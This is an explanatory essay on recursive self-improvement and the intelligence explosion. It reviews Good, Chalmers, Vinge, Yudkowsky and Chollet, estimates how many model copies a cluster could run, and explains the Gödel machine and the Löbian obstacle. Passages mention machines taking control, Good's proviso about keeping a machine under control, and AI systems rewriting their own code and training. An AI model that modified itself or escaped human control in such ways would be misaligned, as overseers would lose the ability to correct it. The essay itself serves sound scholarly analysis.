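# Self-improving artificial general intelligence, the singularity and the solving of hard problems

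## What the singularity account claims and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines take over designing better machines, and machine intelligence then quickly rises far above the human level. Mathematicians were discussing the possibility by the 1950s, a science-fiction writer later named it, and academic philosophers mostly ignored it until about 2010. It is now actively disputed because AI companies talk openly of having one AI system do much of the work of building the next.

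The account at the centre of that dispute makes five claims:

1. People can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, AI research included, at least as well as a skilled person.
2. Such a system can do AI research, and someone will set it to work on it.
3. The systems it helps to build will be better at AI research than it is.
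4. Repeating this step leads far beyond human ability, to superintelligence: a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
5. A superintelligence can solve problems that people cannot.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the usual name for the loop in claims 3 and 4, in which AI helps make more capable AI, which then helps make AI that is more capable still. An intelligence explosion is RSI that takes AI far beyond human ability in a short time.

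Neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed measure. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of research papers, describes general intelligence as "not a fully well-defined term", and researchers mean different things by it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the most gifted people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to showing good sense and dealing with others. A program that outdid every living mathematician but could not run a negotiation would not meet this definition.

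### Good's argument

The standard statement comes from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back to Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Good had also sketched the intelligence explosion earlier, in 1959, when he expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology.

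The version that people quote came six years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so such a machine could produce designs superior to its own. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

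Much of this is true by definition, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines. The open questions are whether anyone can build such a machine and what happens after it produces its first successor.

Good added the proviso that the machine is the last invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. It affects how people would fare in an explosion, not whether one would occur. Good was hopeful about how they would fare, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did not share this hope. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he quoted the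 passage with its proviso and replied that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He also expected the first one to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is close to how the leading systems of 2026 work, though their circuitry exists mostly as software.

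### The silent premise

Good's passage moves from "could design even better machines" to an explosion in a single sentence. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that this assumes the step repeats. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a series in which a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker.

Repetition alone is still not enough for an explosion, because the gains can shrink. Suppose the first redesign makes a system 10 per cent more capable, the next adds 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, yet the total gain approaches about 21 per cent. An explosion also requires each step to yield enough to sustain the next, a premise Good left unstated.

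Later writers on both sides noticed the gap. J. S. Hall observes that if people can build a mind equal to their own, that mind could presumably build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either could improve itself without limit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has defended the idea of an intelligence explosion for decades, agrees that the word "unquestionably" is too strong. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats how much thinking ability a system gains by working to improve itself as an unsolved quantitative problem. Low returns on that work give what he calls an "intelligence fizzle", and very high returns give the explosion.

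### Chalmers's reconstruction

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gives the most careful statement of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His lowest grade is therefore easier to reach than AGI as defined above, and his highest is a very demanding kind of superintelligence.

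The argument then has three premises, each with a time limit and each holding only "absent defeaters".

Chalmers's equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries. He argues that the brain appears to be a machine that people could eventually emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once. Both arguments have a large literature of their own. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

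The extension premise is that AI+ will follow soon after AI, meaning within decades. The argument for it is that people will probably create AI by what he calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation on its own is not extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution all leave room for improvement, so anyone who reaches human-level intelligence by one of these methods can expect to go beyond it.

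The amplification premise is that AI++ will follow soon after AI+, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers argues for it by induction. AI<sub>1</sub> is the first system above the human level, AI<sub>0</sub> is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. AI<sub>1</sub> creates AI<sub>2</sub>, which exceeds it by at least δ, AI<sub>2</sub> creates AI<sub>3</sub>, and after enough steps of that size the result is superintelligence. The induction depends on the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and Good had assumed it without stating it.

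Chalmers acknowledges that opponents should focus on this thesis. It might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. If the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by "much more intelligent". In the thesis's defence, Chalmers notes that it need only hold for one type of system over, say, a hundred steps, provided that those steps add up to superintelligence. He also argues that small differences in ability between people make large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, who helped to create the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on a long tradition of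 mathematics, and we learn little about how a machine compares with its successor by comparing two humans. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers's defence does not rescue them.

Chalmers also qualifies his conclusion with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People, or the machines themselves, might not want to build the next system, or might prevent others from doing so. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to a singularity. He does not define a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity,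 because that would make the argument nearly empty. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, because they mean that the capacity was never there. The qualification makes his conclusion weaker than Good's, since it concerns what machines would be able to bring about and leaves open whether anyone will let them.

Chalmers adds a refinement that bears on the fifth claim. The argument does not need a general notion of intelligence if a specific ability can be used to improve itself. His example is programming, because a system that programs well can write one that programs better. But this version of the argument supports only an explosion in programming ability. Chalmers leaves open whether skill in science, or in anything else people care about, would rise with it.

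### What Vinge and Yudkowsky added

Vinge's 1993 paper, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, shifted the emphasis from the mechanism to its consequences. He allowed for several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer or large network that "wakes up", people joined closely to their machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Once such intelligence drove progress, he expected it to create still greater intelligence in even less time. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

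Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better mind. Discussions of superintelligence often blur the two. He doubted that speed could substitute for a better mind, and suggested that if a dog's mind ran at enormous speed, a thousand years of dog life might still not add up to any human insight.

Yudkowsky described how the loop might start. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discusses the singularity together with what he called "seed AI". *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines this as an AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It may begin with very little intelligence and improve to the human level and beyond. In Good's argument, people must first build a machine that surpasses them, whereas a seed AI only needs to be good enough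 at improving itself. Chalmers grants that this is possible in principle, but thinks it is unclear whether any system below the human level has that ability.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is older than any of these papers. Vinge cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation with John von Neumann in which accelerating progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind, without superhuman minds, and the word has had more than one meaning ever since. Yudkowsky sorted the meanings into three schools in a piece first published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

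- **Accelerating change**, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, while human intuition expects the future to move at the pace of the past. In its strong form the view is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which people can project forward. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, according to LessWrong, is 2045.
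- **The event horizon**, which is Vinge's. Once minds greater than ours shape events, our models of the future stop working, much as an outside observer cannot see past the horizon of a black hole.
- **The intelligence explosion**, which is Good's. Machines design better machines, and the loop runs far past the human level.

Any of these can be true without the others, and the first two are in tension, because anyone who can project the curves forward can still make predictions. Acceleration also doesn't require superhuman minds. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of human minds and the world economy doubles every few months, although no mind is smarter than a person. An intelligence explosion could also follow decades of flat technological progress. Below, "the singularity account" means the intelligence explosion.

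Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a quantity that goes to infinity at a definite date. Some growth equations for AI, starting with the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's in 1985, have such a "finite-time singularity". Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and the intelligence explosion does not depend on that happening.

### How laboratories make a model, and what counts as RSI

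Designing a better machine in 2026 is rather different from a program rewriting its own source code. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically. A computer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, compares its prediction of each next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

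Further training works by trial and error. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits many recent gains in coding and mathematics to one form of it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Training compute is the computation that goes into a released model.

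Researchers usually test new ideas, such as a different network layout or another rule for adjusting the model's parameters, in small training runs before trying them in a large one. The computation used for these tests is called experimental compute. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model each time it produces an answer. A laboratory that uses an AI system to do AI research therefore has to pay for both the inference compute to run the system and the experimental compute to test the ideas it proposes.

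Better training methods increase algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less compute to train a model to a given capability. If a new method matches the old model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The developer can then use less compute or put the saved compute toward a more capable model.

Researchers compare the capabilities of AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range and stops being useful once models solve nearly all of its problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The AI company Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Such indices share the limits of the benchmarks they combine, which, as Salvaggio notes, can assess only the kinds of problem that fit on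 a test.

The "self" in self-improvement is rather loose. An AI that helps with AI research today mostly helps people find a better recipe, which they then use to train a different model. Ord uses "RSI" for the whole range, from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. He includes systems that edit their own files, systems that build a successor from nothing, and loops that soon stop producing gains. By that definition, RSI has already begun in a small way, since AI systems have found a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, written code for new models and run experiments to improve them.

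A definition this broad is convenient for research, but people can mistake evidence of mild self-improvement for evidence of the extreme kind. Salvaggio reports Anthropic's claim in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. By Ord's definition, any of that code used to build the next Claude counts as recursive self-improvement. A seed AI would also have to decide what code was worth writing, judge whether the result was an improvement, and continue without supervision.

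## Why machines are expected to pass the human level

A machine that did research as well as a skilled person might not change much by itself, since the world already has many skilled people. Those who expect it to go further argue mostly from the fact that it is software, which can be moved to a bigger computer or run as thousands of copies without any new insight. So even a machine that never became cleverer than its makers could get much more done.

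### The advantages of being software

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) describes most of the advantages that machines are usually said to have over humans. He defines a hardware advantage as any computing resources beyond the minimum that a digital mind needs to roughly match the processing power and memory of a human brain. The owner of a program can buy more chips, whereas people cannot add to their brains. Nobody knows what that minimum is. For an upload, a detailed software copy of a particular human mind, Sotala cites estimates of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. An AGI could use any algorithm that worked, and some estimates for it are as low as 10<sup>11</sup>. If the hardware arrived well before the software, the first AGI would have far more computing power available than it needed, a situation known as a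 hardware overhang.

Better hardware can make a mind faster, and small differences add up. Sotala points out that a mind running 10 per cent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year. But recent gains in computing have come increasingly from putting more processors side by side, which only speeds up work that splits into parts. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

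1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

With *f* at 0.95, a thousand processors make the task just under 20 times faster, and adding more would never push the speedup past 20. Sotala suggests that the extra hardware could still act as something like a larger working memory, letting a mind pursue more lines of thought at once.

Unlike a person, a trained digital mind can be duplicated as quickly as a computer can copy a file, and the copy costs only the hardware it runs on. The number of skilled workers then depends on the number of machines. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work, and Sotala cites a cost of over $200,000 to raise a child to 18 in the United States.

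A digital mind might also edit itself. It could replace one of its algorithms with a better one from a published paper, or design a new component for a particular kind of problem. It could make thousands of copies of itself, each with a different change, test them over a long period and delete the ones that did not improve. Better algorithms can improve performance more than better hardware does. In one production-planning problem that Sotala cites, performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

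Copies of an AI could share what they learn. If a skill can be separated from the rest of its mind, one copy could master it and pass it to all the others. Developers can already do a crude version of this by training one copy of a model further and then replacing the others with it.

The last main advantage Sotala describes is that digital minds could have goals that help them cooperate. Large groups of people cooperate badly because each member gains by leaving the work to others. Designers might build minds with no self-interest, and copies that shared a single goal would have no reason to shirk. Copying does not guarantee this, though, because copies of a selfish mind would also be selfish. Sotala allows that uploads might cooperate no better than people do. He adds that digital minds might avoid some human failings, such as boredom and the habit of answering an easier question in place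 of a hard one.

Some of these advantages are more certain than others. Copying needs only enough hardware, and today's models can already be copied. Sotala acknowledges that most of the other advantages require a mind that is easy to understand and modify. If intelligence is a collection of specialized tricks with no compact theory behind it, a mind could be slow to improve, even when it is modifying itself.

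### From 1H to 1,000H

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (a 2012 book chapter, first put online by Loosemore in 2011), the AGI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel argue that a human-level machine is enough to start an intelligence explosion. They define an explosion as a rise from human-level general intelligence, which they write as 1H, to around 100H or 1,000H. At 1,000H, a thousand years of new science and technology might arrive in one year, provided that experiments kept up. The usual definition requires the rise to be short, but they set no deadline and would count even a century-long rise as an explosion of sorts.

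Loosemore and Goertzel argue from the definition of AGI. An AGI has all the forms of intelligence that people have, and if people have built one, some people understand how to design it. A sufficiently able AGI could therefore understand its own design and work on improving it. They exclude a machine that is only good enough to do household chores, because progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply people could think. The intelligence explosion starts when an AGI is qualified to work in an AGI laboratory.

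From then on, much of the expected progress comes from copying. Human geniuses have to be "rebuilt from scratch every generation", whereas one expert AGI could be copied to create a community of experts. If the AGI found its own software too complex to improve, it could still move to faster hardware. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and Loosemore and Goertzel consider a thousandfold speed-up from switching to electronics a conservative estimate. They then respond to seven factors that might limit an intelligence explosion, from investment to the speed of light, and conclude that the step from AGI to explosion should not be in serious doubt.

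That confidence seems too high. The fallback to faster hardware works best for an AGI that starts out running at the speed of neurons. Today's AI systems already run on electronic chips, so the first AGI may well have used up much of that thousandfold gain by the time it reaches 1H. Their illustration of 1,000H, a machine that goes from school physics to relativity in a day, is also generous, because a thousandfold speed-up gives it only about 2.7 years of thinking in that time.

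In a reply printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop objects to the premise that an AGI would understand its own design. He argues that people do not understand their own minds, and that they might build an AGI as a neural network whose judgements nobody can explain. AI did develop much as he describes, but his objection is weaker than he supposes. Developers improve language models by changing how they train them, without being able to say what each of the billions of numbers inside does, and an AGI could improve its successor in the same way. Bishop makes stronger objections when he says that the rate of the "explosion" is undefined, and that history offers at most one example of one intelligent species creating another kind of intelligence.

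### How many copies could one cluster run?

Copying is the easiest advantage to quantify. Training a large model takes many chips, and the same chips can run the finished model once training ends. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures covering one day in February 2025 that allow a rough calculation for its V3 and R1 language models. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures.

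- On average, DeepSeek used 226.75 nodes to serve the models, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, or about 1,800 chips in all.
- The models produced 168 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) that day, which is about 1.94 million a second.
- Each answer came out at 20 to 22 tokens a second. Dividing 1.94 million by 21 gives about 93,000 answers in progress at any moment.
- Suppose that the training cluster had 256 such nodes, or 2,048 chips. It could then run about 105,000 copies at once.
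- A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, against perhaps 2,000 for a person. If an hour of its work is worth an hour of a researcher's, the cluster supplies about 460,000 researcher-years every year.

The cluster size is an assumption, and the result scales in proportion to it. The other assumptions matter more. The calculation assumes that all the chips run copies, which leaves none to test the copies' ideas. It also assumes that the copies use as much context as DeepSeek's customers did, an average of about 5,000 tokens for each token produced. A research agent that worked for days might use far more, which would take up memory and leave room for fewer copies. Finally, it assumes that an AGI would need no more computation than V3 or R1, neither of which could do a researcher's whole job. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, the total would fall to 4,600 researcher-years, although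 the AGI's training cluster would presumably be larger too.

The weakest assumption is that an hour of output equals an hour of research, because pace is a poor guide to the value of the work. The pace itself is plausible. Do the Math's *Spare Capacity* reports an estimate by Caltech researchers that human thought proceeds at about 10 bits a second, and 21 tokens a second is not obviously slower. Milkweed's *Compute as People* instead starts from the cost of completing a task with a model, and estimates that half an hour on one H100 chip replaces an hour of expert labour. The estimate applies only to tasks that models could already solve. If an H800 is treated as equivalent to an H100, the same 2,048 chips would supply about 18,000 researcher-years a year, roughly one twenty-fifth of the first figure.

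Even the lower number is much larger than the research staff of any AI company, and a whole company has far more chips than this one cluster. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI has the hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, calls it speculative. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts only agents that could work a 40-hour week on their own. It expects the world total to be lower than most people think, but growing fast.

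The number of copies would probably soon grow. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. If the cost of running an AGI fell at the same rate, the same budget would pay for about thirteen times as many copies a year later.

### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

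DeepSeek's fleet produced nearly two million tokens a second by generating many answers at once, but each answer came out at only about 21 tokens a second. More chips of the same kind would have allowed more answers, but would not necessarily have made any single answer arrive much sooner. This distinction matters because arguments for an intelligence explosion often treat copies, speed and intelligence as interchangeable.

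Hutter separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and asks what each would be like for the participants and for ordinary human observers. If someone moved a simulated world, along with the society of uploads living in it, to a computer a thousand times faster, the uploads would notice nothing inside their world, because their clocks would speed up along with their thoughts. Their hard problems would be as hard as before. If they looked out at our world, it would seem to have slowed almost to a halt. An outside observer would see a thousand years of their history go by in a year.

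Whether the uploads have become more intelligent depends on the test. They would do far better than before on a timed exam but get the same marks on an untimed one. Sotala uses Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Many real environments have time limits, so speed is part of intelligence under this definition. But it cannot be the whole of intelligence, as Vinge's fast-thinking dog illustrates.

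The 105,000 copies could work through an enormous number of problems that a good researcher can solve, but that is a more modest conclusion than "superintelligence". A problem that no copy could solve alone, even with unlimited time, would remain unsolved unless the copies could solve it together. Human scientists quite often manage this, which is a reason to expect that copies would too. But copies of one mind may have less to teach each other than the same number of different people.

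### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the engineer who created the machine-learning library Keras, thinks the whole idea of a mind improving itself is mistaken. Yudkowsky replied almost line by line to Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

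Chollet's main claim is that intelligence is always part of a larger system, and that nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact do not acquire language. Most of what people call human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and institutions. He concludes that no single AI will build a better one by itself, because building an AI takes a civilisation.

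He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average includes worlds of pure noise, and that our world has patterns. He gives the example of predicting tosses of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. A rival rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does slightly better if the coin has that bias, and badly with most other coins. Laplace's rule learns any bias, and a person can also spot that heads and tails are alternating. Laplace's rule is therefore more general than the fixed rule, and a person is more general than Laplace's rule, in any world with regularities. Yudkowsky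 is right about this, so the theorem does not help Chollet.

The point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs experience, but sees no reason why it should need much. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, surpassed all human skill in three days by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why an AGI could not do the same with reasoning or scientific investigation. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the program has the exact rules, gets a clear result from every game, and can play as many games as its hardware can run. In most sciences, the answers have to come from experiments, which take time.

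Chollet also argues that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains are nearly the same, so differences between people tell us little about what a very different mind could do. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide, since nobody could have inferred from the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would not reach the Moon. This reply has some merit, but the source of that gap is disputed. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay drawing on Joseph Henrich's work on human culture, argues that data limits intelligence in both brains and machines. If humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees largely by accumulating knowledge over generations, the comparison partly supports Chollet.

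Yudkowsky disputes the claim that no single mind can outdo a civilisation by citing a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online. He suggests that one somewhat better mind can defeat a great many others because people combine their thoughts poorly through speech. If minds add up this badly, the 460,000 researcher-years mentioned above may also bring much less progress than one would expect from the number. Yudkowsky and Sotala both expect software minds to communicate better, but no one has shown by how much.

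Chollet writes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers to work with, but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. Yudkowsky says progress might then speed up only fiftyfold, but would hardly stay the same. Fifty is a guess, but for Chollet to be right, the true factor would have to be close to one, which is hard to believe.

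Chollet concedes more in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, where he accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real. He objects that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This is a better argument than the one about brains in jars, particularly now that language models learn from a large share of civilisation's writing and can use its software. Each copy of a model starts with much of the environment that Chollet says intelligence requires, but the copies cannot so easily duplicate the supply of chips and laboratories that they would all have to share.

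### What "100 times human intelligence" could mean

Loosemore and Goertzel admit that no measure of general intelligence is precise, objective and usable far beyond the human range. They think the everyday idea of intelligence is good enough, and that an intelligence explosion would produce machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Yet "1,000H" looks like a measurement, and it is unclear what is being multiplied by a thousand.

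IQ cannot serve as a unit of intelligence because it only ranks a person relative to other people. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Benchmark indices such as the ECI can show that one model is ahead of another, but doubling the score does not mean doubling the intelligence either. Chalmers's point about rescaling applies here too, because the choice of scale can determine whether growth looks explosive.

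Speed of thought has a natural unit, since a mind that thinks the same thoughts in a thousandth of the time is a thousand times faster. Loosemore and Goertzel use this sense whenever they resort to faster hardware. Output can also be counted, at least roughly, and their picture of a thousand years of science in one year is a claim about output, which depends on the laboratories and the supply of good problems as well as on the mind. Depth of thought, the quality that separates Einstein from a fast but ordinary physicist, has no such unit. A claim that a machine would have a thousand times human depth has no definite meaning until someone says which problems it would solve that people cannot.

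The word "intelligence" is still useful. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares it to "strength", which is useful shorthand because a person with strong arms usually has a strong grip. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at many others, but this may not be true of machines. A system could then be far better than any human at writing code while remaining worse than a good graduate student at deciding which experiment to run.

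## How a system can improve itself

An AI system such as a chatbot has several layers. The chips are at the bottom. The training method is above them and sets the model's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers. A program around the finished model, often called a scaffold, controls what text the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. An AI that worked on its own design could change any of these layers, but some changes take much longer than others.

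| What changes | What goes in | What comes out | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program around the model | Calls to an existing model and a set of test tasks | The same model, put to better use | Minutes to hours |
| The model's weights | Problems with checkable answers, and training compute | The same network with different numbers | Hours for a small model, weeks or more for a large one |
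| The training method of a successor | Research ideas and experimental compute | A better recipe, and a better model once someone trains one with it | Minutes to test on a tiny model, months for a full-size training run |
| The chips | Circuit designs and a chip factory | Cheaper computation for later models | Years |

The longer each round of improvement takes, the more slowly gains can build on one another. Most published work on self-improvement therefore changes the scaffold, which is only a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code.

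Models already help change their own weights when developers train them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, in which the model also writes the practice problems. AlphaGo Zero's three days of games against itself are a similar example. In all these cases, the model supplied the data for a training procedure that people chose.

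Whichever layer it changes, a system needs a way to tell a good change from a bad one. It can prove in advance that the change will help, or it can try the change and measure the result.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the proof-based approach in full. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. "Worth making" has an exact meaning here. The machine's utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

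*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E<sub>μ</sub>[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

In this formula, *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r* is the reward at each time step and *T* is the last step. E<sub>μ</sub> is the average over the ways the environment might behave, weighted by a probability distribution μ.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, the rewards, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment.

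1. The problem-solving program deals with the environment as well as it can.
2. Meanwhile, the proof searcher runs through short programs called proof techniques. Each one can write a candidate replacement for the machine's software and derive theorems from the axioms.
3. After each derivation, the machine can check whether the latest theorem is a "target theorem". This states that utility will be higher if the machine switches to the replacement at a given time than if it does not.
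4. If it is, and that time has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the replacement. The replacement may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. Otherwise, the search continues.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal". If the machine does not switch, it goes on searching and may find a better replacement later, so the utility of not switching includes the value of those later finds. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore shows that it is better than waiting. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the axioms are consistent and compares the rewrite only with what the existing searcher would have found. The machine may not end up with the best possible program.

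Some target theorems would be easy to prove. Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out. The machine only has to show whether its utility is higher with or without the change, so it does not need to calculate either value.

### Why such proofs are out of reach

Finding the first useful proof could take a very long time. Schmidhuber's machine may later speed up its proof searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the initial one. That searcher gives each proof technique *w* a share *P*(*w*) = *K*<sup>−length</sup> of the running time, where *K* is the number of instructions in the language and the length is that of *w*. If the technique needs *f* steps to produce its proof, the search takes at most on the order of *f*/*P*(*w*) steps. Computer scientists call this an optimal order of complexity because 1/*P*(*w*) does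 not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but 1/*P*(*w*) can be enormous. With 10 instructions to choose from, a technique 30 instructions long gets a share of 10<sup>−30</sup>. A computer that ran 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second could then need about 30,000 years to run a single step of that technique.

The machine must also ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Faster hardware cannot remove this limit, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Schmidhuber's argument that this should not worry anyone, because humans could not do much with such an improvement either, isn't convincing, since AI researchers regularly adopt changes because they worked when tried, without any proof that they are useful.

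The most serious difficulty is writing the axioms. They can include probability theory, which allows proofs about odds, but they must also describe the possible environments formally. For a coding assistant, that would mean describing the software it might work on and how billions of weights respond to it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs software tests. The tool might help one model and confuse another, depending on how its developers trained it, and nobody knows how to derive the effect from first principles. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automated algorithm design, notes that nobody had found a feasible way to implement the Gödel machine until language-model agents arrived. The systems that followed did not use proofs.

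### The Löbian obstacle

Even a machine with unlimited time would have trouble proving that it could rely on its successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Löb's theorem, as stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), is that if a logical system can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true", it can also prove *X*. So even a sound system can prove that a statement is true if provable only when it can already prove the statement.

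Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a logic called T, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a more capable successor that follows the same rule.

1. The first agent cannot go through everything its successor will ever do, because the successor is supposed to have ideas that the first agent would not.
2. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe.
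3. For a particular action *b*, the guarantee reads "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that sentence only if it can prove outright that *b* is safe.

So the first agent can give the guarantee only for actions that T already proves safe, not as a general rule. If T proved the general rule, it would also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and therefore, by Löb's theorem, that 0 = 1.

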